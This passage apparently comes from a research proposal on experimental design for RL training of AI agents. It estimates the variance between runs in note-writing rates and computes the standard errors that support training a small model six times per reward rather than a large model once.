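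Some behaviours were much steadier than accuracy. In all three runs the model reasoned in Greek, and its typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long. But the share of answers missing the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%. Writing a note may be more like adding that final line, since both are small steps an agent can leave out after finishing the main work.

These were supervised fine-tuning runs, and RL can be more consistent. *MLToolBench* (2026) ran RL three times with each of two training methods, always starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. On tasks like those in training, one method averaged 68.7% and the other 47.9%, with standard deviations of 1 point or less. Three runs were enough to detect a difference that large. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the rates of specific failure types varied more between runs than overall accuracy did, with standard deviations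 of up to 3.3 points. The rate of note-writing may therefore vary between runs even when the success rate is steady.

Verma accepts a single run for measurements such as processing speed, where the variation within the run can put a limit on the error, but not for a gain of 2 points from RL. In the proposed experiment, suppose the gap between same-session and later-session notes has a standard deviation of $\tau = 6$ points across repeat runs. With $R$ runs per reward, each tested on its own $n$ sequences per cell, the comparison between the two rewards has a standard error of

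$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\left(2\tau^2 + \frac{v}{n}\right)},$$

where $v$ is the sum of the four $p(1-p)$ terms, here 0.825, and $\tau$ is written as 0.06. With one run per reward and 200 sequences per cell, the margin on the 30-point difference is about 21 points. Increasing the test to 1,200 sequences per cell reduces it only to 17. Six runs per reward, each tested on 200 sequences per cell, use the same number of test sequences and reduce the margin to about 10. The single-run margins also assume that the experimenter knows $\tau$, which one run can't reveal.

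The analysis should account for randomness in both the training seeds and the test data. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) proposes a method for this, the Multi-Bootstrap, though its confidence intervals will be rough with only six runs. *evalci* (2026) describes software for the remaining calculations, including standard errors for grouped data, corrections for multiple comparisons and sample size estimates.

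Twelve runs are realistic only with a small model. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the size of Luo and colleagues' agent, the twelve runs would take under 2,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 300,000 at the scale of Seq-RL. The result might not hold for larger models, but training a small model six times with each reward would give better evidence of the reward's effect than training a large model once with each.
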